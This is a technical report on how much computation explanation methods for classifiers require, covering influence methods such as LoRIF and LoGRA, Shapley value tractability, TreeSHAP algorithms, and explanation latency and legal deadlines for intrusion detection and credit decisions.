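LoGRA, an earlier system, compresses gradients by random projection. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the gradient is a table of 2.4 million numbers. Shrinking both sides by a factor of 8 leaves a 96-by-384 table of about 37,000 numbers. The explainer then has to read these tables from disk for all training examples, which took 96% of the query time in one test.

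Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress further by approximating each table as the product of one column and one row. This reduces 37,000 numbers to 480. They also simplify the inverse Hessian. Let $G$ be the matrix of all stored training gradients, $V$ the $r$ directions in which those gradients are strongest, and $\Sigma$ the strengths. Then

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top (G^\top G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\, g_{\text{test}}^\top g_z \;-\; \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\,(V^\top g_{\text{test}})^\top \Big(\Sigma^{-2} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} V^\top g_z$$

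The first term is the plain similarity between the two gradients. The second reduces the weight of directions that many training examples share, since similarity in those directions does little to distinguish one example from the others. The explainer does not need to build the full matrix, whose size grows with the square of the gradient's length.

Each step loses accuracy. To measure it, Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of the data, five times each, and checked how well the summed scores predicted the models' losses. The accuracy in the table is the resulting rank correlation, and the times are for a batch of 487 queries on one high-end GPU:

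| Method | Accuracy | Storage for gradients or statistics | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing all gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF with projection only and a simplified Hessian | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB | 26 minutes |
| LoRIF, 32 columns and rows per table | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoRIF, one column and row per table | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
| LoRIF, one column and row, stronger projection | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
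| LoGRA, moderate projection | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |

Cutting the time from 20 hours to 287 seconds loses 13% of EK-FAC's accuracy, which seems worthwhile. Cutting it further to 2.9 seconds loses 65%. The most accurate version of LoRIF with compressed tables is slower than LoGRA, so its advantage over LoGRA is accuracy.

None of these correlations is high, and the effect of removing half the data is easier to predict than the effect of removing one example. Li, Le and colleagues tested single removals on a small task with 1,024 training examples, averaging over 50 random seeds to reduce noise. The rank correlation with the true effects was 0.40 for LoRIF's scores and 0.36 for LoGRA's.

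Dividing 2.9 seconds by 487 queries gives about 6 milliseconds per query, but a single query would take much longer because the explainer still has to go through the whole index. The batch figures therefore don't directly show how long an analyst with one alert would wait.

### Larger models and the cost of the index

Before the first query, the explainer has to compute a gradient for every training example. This takes far longer than the queries themselves:

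| Model | Training examples | Building the index | Storage | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, fastest version | 233,000 | 18 minutes | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s for 487 queries |
| GPT-2 small, most accurate compressed version | 233,000 | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 287 s for 487 queries |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 s for 1,000 queries |
| Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 222 s for 1,000 queries |

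For Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, LoGRA needed 1,815 GiB and 1,088 seconds for the same 1,000 queries. LoGRA's index took 180 hours to build. LoRIF's took six hours longer, but its faster queries make up for that after about 25 batches.

An index works for only one version of a model. Building one for Apertus takes 186 hours on this hardware, which is more than a week, so an operator who retrained the model weekly would never have a finished index for the current version. These experiments also cover only the examples used to fine-tune the models, cut to 1,024 tokens each for OLMo and 512 for Apertus. Indexing the much larger body of text from the first stage of training is not yet feasible.

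Retraining models of this size many times to check the scores is impractical. Li, Le and colleagues instead take one more training step on the highest-ranked examples and measure how much more probable the model's answer becomes. For Apertus, the increase was 0.26% with LoRIF and 0.18% with LoGRA. On GPT-2 small, this measure rose together with the retraining-based one. But Nguyen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because gradient-based scores in their experiments matched the effect of one more training step but not of retraining.

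Most security classifiers are far smaller. A network with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian of 100 million entries, about 0.4 GB, and uncompressed gradients for a million training flows would take about 40 GB. For such a model, computation is a minor obstacle, and the main problems are noise in training and interpreting the scores. Decision-tree ensembles need different methods because they have no parameter gradients to compare.

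### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of the institute's OLMo language models for long passages that match a model's output word for word. It uses no gradients and returns matches within seconds. The search covers the full training text, including text from the first stage of training, which influence methods cannot yet handle.

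A match shows that an output and a training example share text, but it doesn't show that the example influenced the output. If a sentence appears 1,000 times in the training text, every copy is a perfect match, but removing any one of them would hardly change the model. A training example can also influence an output without matching it. The poisoned instructions about Biden made the model's answers more negative, and an answer can be negative without repeating any of the instructions' wording.

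Li, Le and colleagues tested a related shortcut, RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representation of them is to that of the query. It took 0.15 seconds for the 487 queries on GPT-2 small, but its accuracy at predicting the effect of retraining was 0.01. This is only indirect evidence about text matching, because RepSim compares representations instead of words. Text matching is the right tool for finding out whether a model copied a passage, and the passage's influence score would not be enough to establish that.

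## How much computation feature attributions require

Feature attributions need no index of training data, so most of their cost comes from running the model. The number of runs varies enormously:

| Explainer | Model runs for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | 10 to 50 of each |
| Integrated gradients | $M$ of each, usually 20 to 300 |
| LIME | 1 forward pass per altered copy, hundreds to thousands |
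| KernelSHAP | 1 forward pass per sampled set and background input |
| Shapley values from the definition | $2^d$ forward passes per background input |

The gradient takes one backward pass whether there are 32 features or 150,000. KernelSHAP takes one forward pass for each combination of a feature set and a background flow, so 1,000 sets and 100 background flows require 100,000 passes. A GPU can run many of these passes in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If an explanation takes 1,000 passes, explaining one decision in a thousand doubles the system's computation.

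Calculating Shapley values directly from the definition quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A flow with 39 features has $2^{39}$ subsets of features, about 550 billion. Scoring them all takes over six days if each subset takes one microsecond and a single baseline is used for the missing features. It takes 72 minutes for 32 features and about one second for 20.

### When exact Shapley values are feasible

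Exact Shapley values can be computed faster for some models. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average score, up to a polynomial factor. One direction follows from completeness, the property that the Shapley values sum to the score minus the average score. Subtracting that sum from the score therefore gives the average.

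The other direction uses the fact that the Shapley formula weights a set only by its size. Let $v_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all sets of $k$ features, out of $n$. For yes-or-no features,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k = (1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ is the model's average score after raising each feature's probability $p$ of matching the explained input to $(p+z)/(1+z)$. Computing this average for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine every $v_k$. For a classifier with 39 features, the explainer does this twice per feature, over the other 38 features, once with the feature present and once with it absent. That takes 78 averages per feature, or 3,042 in all, instead of scores for 550 billion subsets.

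The averages are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose individual solutions are easy to check. A fast algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Shapley values are computationally hard to compute for the probability but easy to compute for the sum, because the sum is linear. An engineer can therefore avoid the problem by explaining the sum, also called the raw score, although the attributions then describe a different quantity.

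Dependence between features makes matters worse. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared ways of filling in missing features:

| Model | Filled in without regard to the known features | Filled in consistently with them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one tree, sum of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent, otherwise hard |
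| Trees that vote for a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

The consistent version, which avoids impossible flows, is thus intractable in general, even for a single tree. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the expected scores can be hard to compute even for a model that simply returns one of its features, if the features depend on each other through a common cause. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) avoids this problem for decision trees by averaging only over feature orderings that respect the causal graph. The resulting asymmetric Shapley values are tractable, but they no longer treat all features alike.

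These theorems describe how computation grows for the worst model in a class, so they do not predict how long a particular explanation takes. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves #P-hardness even for neural additive models, which add up separate small networks, one per feature. The proof encodes a counting problem in a network with a single input. In practice, an engineer would average that network's output over the background data, which takes one evaluation per row.

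Even when exact feature attributions are hard to compute, a good estimate may still be possible. *Verified SHAP* (2026) takes an approach between exact computation and estimation for neural networks, computing provable bounds on the exact values.

### TreeSHAP and the cost of depth

Exact calculation is practical mainly for trees. Suppose one leaf of a tree adds 4 to the attack score, and a flow reaches it only if its packet rate is high, it lasts more than a second and it uses TCP. The flagged flow has a high rate, lasts a tenth of a second and uses TCP. A background flow has a low rate, lasts three seconds and uses TCP.

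A mixture of the two flows reaches the leaf only if it takes its rate from the flagged flow and its duration from the background flow. Suppose the features are switched one at a time from the background flow's values to the flagged flow's. If the rate is switched before the duration, the first switch adds 4 and the second removes it. In the opposite order, neither switch changes the leaf's contribution. Averaged over both orders, this leaf contributes 2 to the rate's Shapley value, −2 to the duration's and 0 to every other feature's, whether the flow has three features or 39.

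Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used this structure in TreeSHAP. The algorithm walks through each tree once, keeping track of how many feature sets of each size lead to each leaf. By default it uses no background flows. When a feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each. This is called path-dependent SHAP. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and a maximum depth of $D$, one explanation takes on the order of

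$$T \cdot L \cdot D^2$$

steps. A boosted ensemble of 100 trees with depth 6 has at most 64 leaves per tree, which gives about 230,000 steps. A random forest of 500 trees with 5,000 leaves each and depth 30 gives 2.25 billion, nearly 10,000 times as many. Forests often grow this deep because each tree keeps splitting until its leaves hold only a few training examples, whereas XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6.

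Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, timed TreeSHAP on models of different sizes. On census data, explaining predictions for 1,000 people took 0.004 seconds with 10 trees of depth 6, and 7.8 seconds with 1,000 trees of depth 16. The number of trees alone can be a misleading guide to runtime, because the size of each tree also matters. An ensemble of 8,000 trees averaging 2.4 leaves per tree took 0.18 seconds, while one of 1,000 trees averaging 3,700 leaves took 29 seconds.

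Tree depth also affects the accuracy of attributions. TreeSHAP is exact in theory, but beyond depth 32 its rounding errors grew until the attributions no longer summed to the score. An engineer with a very deep forest should check this sum before treating the attributions as exact.

### Faster algorithms for trees

Path-dependent SHAP has another weakness. Two trees that compute the same function can get different explanations, because the training counts stored along their branches differ. Background SHAP avoids this by filling in missing features from a real dataset, but the original algorithm repeats the work for every background row. Researchers have therefore attacked two costs, the depth and the size of the background:

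| Algorithm | Steps per explained input | One-time preparation |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | $TLD^2$ | – |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2, path-dependent | $TLD$ | $TL\,2^D D$ |
| Linear TreeShap, path-dependent | $TLD$ | – |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP, path-dependent | $TL$ | – |
| Original background SHAP, $m$ rows | $mTLD$ | – |
| Woodelf, $m$ rows | $TLD$ | $mTL + TL\,3^D D$ |
| WoodelfHD, $m$ rows | $TLD$ | $mTL + TL\,2^D D^2$ |

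*Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) saves time per input by first preparing a table that covers every possible pattern along a branch, but this preparation work doubles with each extra level of the tree. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) saves the same time without a table by calculating with polynomials, but it is numerically unstable.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP starts from another formula for the Shapley value. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability $p$, and let $B_i(p)$ be the average contribution of feature $i$. Then

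$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 B_i(p)\,dp$$

In the two-feature classifier from the start of the report, packet rate adds 0.4 if the size is unknown and 0.7 if it is known. So $B(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p$, and its average over $p$ is 0.55, the Shapley value found earlier. For a tree, $B_i$ is a polynomial whose degree is lower than the number of distinct features on the longest branch. Standard numerical integration with eight values of $p$ gave results as precise as the computer's number format allows, even for very deep trees.

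On twelve XGBoost models, the new algorithm was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, with the largest gains on deep ensembles. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version. The gains were greater for pairwise interactions, which measure how much one feature's contribution depends on another. Computing all pairs for the large census model took 325 milliseconds per person with TreeSHAP and 24 with the new algorithm.

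GPUs help mainly with large models. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) reported speedups of up to 19 times over 40 CPU cores, and up to 340 times for interactions. But in the 2026 timings, GPUTreeShap was slower than the CPU on three of the four small ensembles. Quadrature-TreeSHAP's GPU version was 1.8 to 7 times as fast as GPUTreeShap.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) noticed in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* that many background rows are interchangeable in background SHAP, because rows that satisfy the same conditions on a branch have the same effect at its leaf. Their algorithm, Woodelf, counts how many rows share each pattern of satisfied conditions and calculates the effect of each pattern once. On the KDD Cup 1999 intrusion data, this cut the running time from an estimated eight years to 162 seconds.

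The table of patterns triples with each level of depth. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, found a regularity in it that lets the explainer store only one diagonal, so the work roughly doubles per level instead. They explained 118,108 card transactions with 472,432 background rows and 100 trees:

| Depth | Original algorithm (estimated) | PLTreeSHAP | Woodelf | WoodelfHD | WoodelfHD on GPU |
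|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s | 18 s |
| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 hours | 58 min | 104 s | 99 s |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 hours (estimated) | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 s | 171 s |
| 18 | 173 days | Out of memory | Out of memory | 24 min | 4.6 min |
| 21 | 209 days | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours | 12 min |

PLTreeSHAP, an earlier method, also avoids repeating the work for every background row. The table shows that an algorithm's complexity class is a poor guide to its running time. Woodelf finishes in 12 seconds at depth 6 even though it is exponential in depth, while the original polynomial algorithm would take months.

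The estimates of months are a little unfair because the widely used shap package caps the background at 100 rows. Scaled down to 100 rows, the estimates fall to about 10 minutes at depth 6 and 64 minutes at depth 21, which is faster than WoodelfHD's three hours on a CPU. The main benefit of the new algorithms is that they make a large background practical.

A large background makes attributions more repeatable. TreeSHAP has no sampling error for a given background, but a background of 100 rows is itself a random sample. If a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 across background rows, a different 100 rows would typically shift its average by a few hundredths. With all 472,432 rows, the standard error is 0.0004.

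These are also batch timings, and a live system receives its flows one at a time. WoodelfHD discards each leaf's results once it has processed the batch, so a system that had to answer instantly would need to store them. Storing them takes about 10 megabytes for 100 trees of depth 6, but could take up to 40 gigabytes for trees of depth 12 with 2,024 leaves each.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the integral formula from trees to any model whose score is a weighted sum of products with one factor per feature. This includes logistic regression if the explainer reports odds instead of probabilities, but not ordinary neural networks. The user sets an error tolerance, and the algorithm calculates beforehand how many values of $p$ will keep every attribution's error below it. This guarantee does not cover rounding errors. For a survival model with 396,065 features,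 the exact calculation took about five minutes on a GPU, and allowing an error of one millionth cut this to 0.36 seconds.

### Does sampling make explanations cheap?

For models without such structure, the explainer has to sample. Sampling reduces the computation time from six days to seconds. The number of seconds depends on how repeatable the explanation needs to be.

Take a classifier with 39 features in which the Shapley values of packet rate and duration differ by 0.05. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one random order of arrival to the next. Each order requires 39 new sets, and each set requires one model run per background flow. With 100 background flows and one microsecond per run:

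| Random orders | Model runs | Time | Chance of ranking the two wrongly | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15,600 | 0.016 s | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 62,400 | 0.06 s | 16% | 27% |
| 64 | 249,600 | 0.25 s | 2% | 4% |
| 256 | 998,400 | 1.0 s | 0.003% | 0.006% |

Cutting the time from a quarter of a second to 16 milliseconds raises the chance of disagreement from 4% to 43%. If the two values differed by 0.01 instead of 0.05, each row would need 25 times as many orders for the same reliability. Only a small model is likely to run in one microsecond. At one millisecond per run, even four orders would take nearly 16 seconds.

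For a tree ensemble, sampling can take much more computation than TreeSHAP, which also avoids sampling error. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that low-variance sampling for their kidney-disease dataset, with 333 features, would take almost two days of CPU time, and over three years for interactions.

Better estimators get more precision from the same number of runs. KernelSHAP samples very small and very large sets of features more often than mid-sized ones. With 32 features, it is about eight times as likely to choose a set of one feature as a set of 16. Leverage SHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), samples sets according to how much each could influence the regression, which makes every set size equally likely. According to *RelShap* (2026), Leverage SHAP then reweights the sampled sets so that it still fits the same regression as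 KernelSHAP.

Another approach fits a simpler model $g$ to the sampled scores and uses the fact that Shapley values add up:

$$\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(f - g)$$

The explainer calculates the first term exactly and samples only the second. If $g$ leaves a tenth of the original spread, the explainer needs a hundredth of the samples for the same precision. Leaving out the second term would be faster, but according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the estimate might then never reach the right answer, however many queries the explainer makes.

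How much these methods help depends on the model. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses the correction above, and with a linear $g$ its average error ranged from $2 \times 10^{-8}$ on a property dataset to $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ on bike rentals. A sample size that is ample for one classifier may therefore be far too small for another.

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP on linear regressions with 20 random seeds, and both matched the exact attributions up to rounding every time. In a linear model, a feature contributes the same amount regardless of which other features are known, so the regression that these explainers fit is exact once the sampled feature sets are varied enough. Interactions between features increase the number of samples needed.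 An engineer who tests an explainer's repeatability on a nearly linear model will underestimate how many samples a more complicated model needs.

### Amortised explainers

Amortised explainers exist for Shapley values as well as for counterfactuals. FastSHAP, the best-known example, trains a network $\phi(x; \theta)$ to output all of an input's attributions at once. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x, S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x; \theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

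where $x$ is a random training input and the set $S$ comes from KernelSHAP's distribution. This is KernelSHAP's regression, solved for all inputs together. The network never needs a finished explanation to learn from, and a few sets per input are enough at each step because similar inputs share what it learns. To avoid averaging over background rows, FastSHAP usually trains another model that accepts inputs with missing features.

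Once trained, the explainer takes about as long to run as an ordinary prediction, but training it requires many model runs. For example, training on 100,000 flows with 32 sets per flow and 50 passes through the data takes 160 million runs. KernelSHAP could use the same number of runs to explain 80,000 flows, with 2,000 sets per flow and one run per set. An operator who explains 10,000 alerts a week would therefore need to use the explainer for eight weeks before it began to save computation. If the classifier changes every week, the explainer needs retraining each time and never saves computation at that rate.

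A perfectly trained network would return exact Shapley values for inputs like those in its training data, but a real one makes errors that vary in size between inputs. Unlike a sampling estimator, it provides no standard error. It gives the same explanation every time for the same input, because nothing is random after training. Retraining it with a new seed produces a slightly different explainer, so an examiner who wants to reproduce an old explanation needs the old explainer's weights.

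The bigger danger in security work is an input unlike the training data. Suppose the attack score is the sum of three readings, and the third was always zero during training. The network may have learned to attribute to each of the first two readings its own value and to ignore the third. If a new kind of attack then produces the readings (0.1, 0, 0.9), the score is 1.0 and the correct attributions equal the readings, but the network outputs (0.1, 0, 0).

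Checking that the attributions sum to the score would not expose this error, because FastSHAP normally corrects the sum by dividing any gap equally among the features. The analyst sees (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which adds up to 1.0 but suggests the wrong interpretation. KernelSHAP would get this case right because it queries the classifier about the new flow.

The gap before the correction is therefore worth recording, and computing it takes almost no extra work. Here it is 0.9 out of a score of 1.0, which is an obvious warning. Errors on different features can cancel, so a small gap does not prove accuracy. An operator can catch some of those cases by running KernelSHAP on a small random share of live flows, with enough samples to tell the network's error from sampling noise.

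## When an explanation must be ready in a live system

A latency budget is the total time a system allows between an event and its response, divided among the steps in between. For a network flow, these steps might be computing the features, running the classifier, explaining the result and acting on it. The budget has to cover slow cases too, so engineers also look at tail latency, the time within which nearly all requests, often 99%, finish. Tail latency can be far longer than the average. Ignatiev and colleagues' search for every closest counterfactual reached its 300-second limit in 11% of cases, so its 99th percentile was at least 300 seconds.

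Most live uses of a classifier don't require an explanation within milliseconds, even though the classifier itself usually decides that fast. Either nobody needs the explanation before acting on the decision, or the person who does can wait much longer. People often argue for very fast explainers by assuming that someone needs the explanation before acting, and concluding that it must arrive as quickly as the decision.

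### Who waits for the explanation

Automatic blocking has the tightest deadline. If an attacker sends 100,000 packets per second, each millisecond of delay lets 100 more through. But a program that blocks every flow with an attack score above a threshold does not use the explanation, so it can compute the explanation afterwards. The explanation has to come first only if it determines the action, as when Galwaduge and Samarabandu turn counterfactuals into firewall rules. Even then, the system could block the flagged flow at once and install the general rule a few seconds later.

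An analyst needs the explanation on opening the alert. If alerts typically sit in a list for half a minute, the explainer has that long to run. If it starts only when the analyst clicks, it has as long as a person will wait, perhaps a second or two. Even the rule-respecting version of LIME, which takes about 1.7 seconds, roughly meets that limit. Predictions about slower processes allow more time. For the hospital cases and other event logs that Yaacov and colleagues study, an explanation may be useful at any point before the next event, which can be hours away.

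Lenders in the United States have weeks to explain why they refused an application. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, so the explanation can legally arrive up to 120 days after the lender receives the completed application.

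The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change this 30-day deadline, which still appears in the official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments that took effect on 21 July concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes a 2022 circular about notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, but the regulation itself remains in place.

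For a lender, accuracy is a harder requirement than the thirty-day deadline. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If an explainer's top four features change from run to run, the same refusal could produce two different notices. Thirty days is enough time to take more samples, but the lender would still have to choose a baseline.

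The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed or among all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 for income and 15 for length of residence. If those who barely passed average 30 and 22, income has the larger shortfall, but if all applicants average 32 and 30, length of residence does. A notice giving either factor as the main reason would be acceptable.

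The position is less settled in the European Union. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of significant adverse decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, but it sets no time limit. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in *Article 113*. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that these include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. For the systems covered by Article 86, such as those used in employment, education and access to essential services, the postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027.

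The right to an explanation therefore formally applies already, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before that date. Operators of systems on the market by then are also largely exempt until the system's design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

An older right to an explanation, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not depend on this classification. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to let them understand and challenge the decision. Article 12 of the GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to answer such a request.

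### Timing TreeSHAP on an intrusion detector

When many alerts need explanations quickly, the choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of explainer. Tolay (August 2026) measured this in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* using CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from a test network of 105 Internet of Things (IoT) devices. The dataset covers harmless traffic and 33 kinds of attack, in 46.8 million rows with 39 features each.

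About 55% of the rows were exact duplicates. A random split would have put copies of the same flow into both the training and the test data, so Tolay removed the duplicates, along with flows that had conflicting labels. This left 20.6 million distinct flows, none of which appeared in more than one part of the split. The "natural" test set kept the dataset's proportion of attacks, 95%. A balanced test set contained 327,026 flows, half of them attacks.

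Tolay trained three tree-based classifiers on the same five million flows:

- a single decision tree with a maximum depth of 20
- a random forest of 150 trees with the same maximum depth
- an XGBoost ensemble of 300 trees with a maximum depth of 8.

All three caught about 97% of attacks. They differed more in false alarms, flagging 0.97%, 0.23% and 0.46% of harmless flows respectively. A logistic regression flagged 31% of harmless flows, which would make it useless in practice.

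Tolay then timed predictions and TreeSHAP explanations on a PC with a ten-core processor, for batches of up to 5,000 flows:

| Classifier | Predict 1 flow | Explain 1 flow | Ratio | Predict 5,000 flows | Explain 5,000 flows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 25 | 0.4 ms | 5.6 s | 13,026 |
| Random forest | 14 ms | 126 ms | 9 | 25 ms | 701 s | 28,217 |
| XGBoost | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 12 | 4.1 ms | 1.5 s | 358 |

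For 5,000 flows, explaining the forest took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost and 124 times as long as explaining the single tree. The second ratio is roughly in line with the forest's 150 trees. For one flow, explaining the forest took 38 times as long as explaining XGBoost, which is the more relevant figure for a system that explains each alert as it arrives.

XGBoost's time per flow fell from 3.3 milliseconds to 0.29 in large batches, while the other two hardly changed. Its shallow trees help at any batch size, since TreeSHAP's computation grows with the square of the tree depth. The extra gain in large batches probably comes from software that spreads a batch over several processor cores. Tolay did not fix the number of threads, so some of the 476-fold difference may be due to the software rather than the trees.

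The explanation times for 5,000 flows come from single runs, and Tolay gives no tail latencies. An IoT gateway would probably be much slower than the PC, though the order of the three classifiers may well stay the same.

### Why the ratios mislead

Papers often report the ratio of explanation time to prediction time. This ratio falls when predictions are slower, even if explanations are no faster. For a single flow, the random forest has by far the slowest explanations of the three classifiers, but it also has the lowest ratio because its prediction takes 14 milliseconds.

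Batch size distorts the ratio even more. When the batch grows from one flow to 5,000, the forest's ratio rises from 9 to 28,217, but the time per explanation rises by only 12%, from 126 to 140 milliseconds. Nearly all of the ratio's increase occurs because predicting 5,000 flows takes less than twice as long as predicting one. The single tree shows the same effect at 5,000 flows, where its ratio is 36 times XGBoost's but its explanations take only about four times as long.

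A ratio can help with planning total computing capacity if both times are measured at the batch sizes the system will use. Setting a latency budget requires the explanation time in seconds.

### The cheaper explanations were less stable

Tolay also tested how much the explanations changed when the input changed slightly. The test used 100 flows, half of them attacks, and added small random changes to nine continuous features such as traffic rate and packet size. The typical change was 1% of a feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay kept an altered flow only if the predicted class stayed the same and the attack probability changed by no more than 0.05. The probability limit makes this test stricter than the earlier stability tests that checked only the label.

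| Classifier | Top-5 overlap (Jaccard) | Rank correlation | Drift, harmless flows | Drift, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.981 | 0.046 | 0.279 |
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.985 | 0.048 | 0.144 |
| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.961 | 0.135 | 0.242 |

Drift is the total change in the attributions relative to their size. XGBoost had the lowest top-five overlap, by more than sampling error would explain. In the median comparison, its two top-five lists shared four features, while the other classifiers' lists were identical. The forest's explanations were more stable with twice the noise (0.859) than XGBoost's were with half the noise (0.818).

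TreeSHAP calculates exact values for all three classifiers, so the difference comes from the classifiers themselves, not from approximation. Whether the forest's extra stability is worth 38 times the computation depends on how the explanation is used. An analyst who looks at the top two or three features may never notice the swap, but it would affect a program that acts on the exact list.

For every classifier, attributions drifted more on attacks than on harmless flows, which matters because analysts will mostly read explanations of attacks. The test may have caused part of this difference, because changing the minimum, average and maximum packet size separately can produce impossible flows, particularly in a flood of identical packets, where all three are equal. Tolay limited each feature to a realistic range but concedes that the altered flows are not complete protocol-level traffic.

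A fast and stable explanation can still be unhelpful. XGBoost's built-in importance measure concentrated on a feature called Number, which has a median of 10 for harmless flows and 100 for attacks. These round values look more like a result of how the dataset's creators grouped packets than a property of attacks, although Tolay leaves this open. When Tolay retrained XGBoost without Number, the F1 score changed by about 0.00002. An explanation that attributes a prediction mostly to Number could therefore describe the original classifier accurately but give an analyst very little information about the attack.

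### When alerts arrive faster than explanations

At 5,000 flows, the forest's throughput was 7.135 explanations per second. In a system with six or seven alerts a second, some would still have to queue because alerts do not arrive at even intervals.

The simplest queueing model has one process that explains alerts in order of arrival. Alerts arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and explanation times vary randomly around an average of $1/\mu$. For $\lambda < \mu$, the mean delay from an alert's arrival to its finished explanation is

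$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

and 99% of explanations finish within $4.6\,W$. With $\mu = 7.135$:

| Alerts per second | Share of capacity | Mean delay | 99% finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0.24 s | 1.1 s |
| 5 | 70% | 0.47 s | 2.2 s |
| 6 | 84% | 0.88 s | 4.1 s |
| 7 | 98% | 7.4 s | 34 s |
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 29 s | 132 s |

Increasing the rate from six alerts per second to seven makes the mean delay eight times as long. The modelled delays are somewhat too long, because TreeSHAP's computation times vary less than they do in the model. If every explanation took exactly the same time, the mean delay would be 0.5 seconds at six alerts per second and 3.8 seconds at seven. However, real alerts come in bursts, which makes the delays longer again.

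When alerts arrive faster than the system can process them, the delay grows without limit. At ten alerts per second, the queue grows by 2.9 alerts every second. After an hour it holds about 10,300 alerts, and clearing it would take 24 minutes even if no more arrived.

False alarms alone can bring the explainer close to overload. With 3,000 harmless flows per second, the forest's false-alarm rate of 0.23% produces 6.8 alerts per second and a mean delay of about three seconds. An attack that adds one more alert per second then overloads the explainer when analysts most need it. XGBoost has twice the false-alarm rate, but each of its alerts takes 3.3 milliseconds to explain, so the system can explain about 300 per second one at a time.

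### Explaining fewer alerts

Under selective explanation, a system explains only the decisions that a rule selects. Tolay compared several such rules. Explaining only the flows classified as attacks reduced the number of explanations by about 51% on the balanced test set, but left every missed attack unexplained because the classifier had labelled it harmless. Explaining only uncertain flows, with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6, reduced the number by over 99.5% but left out almost every attack. Explaining both groups covered only a few of the missed attacks, because most were not near the decision threshold.

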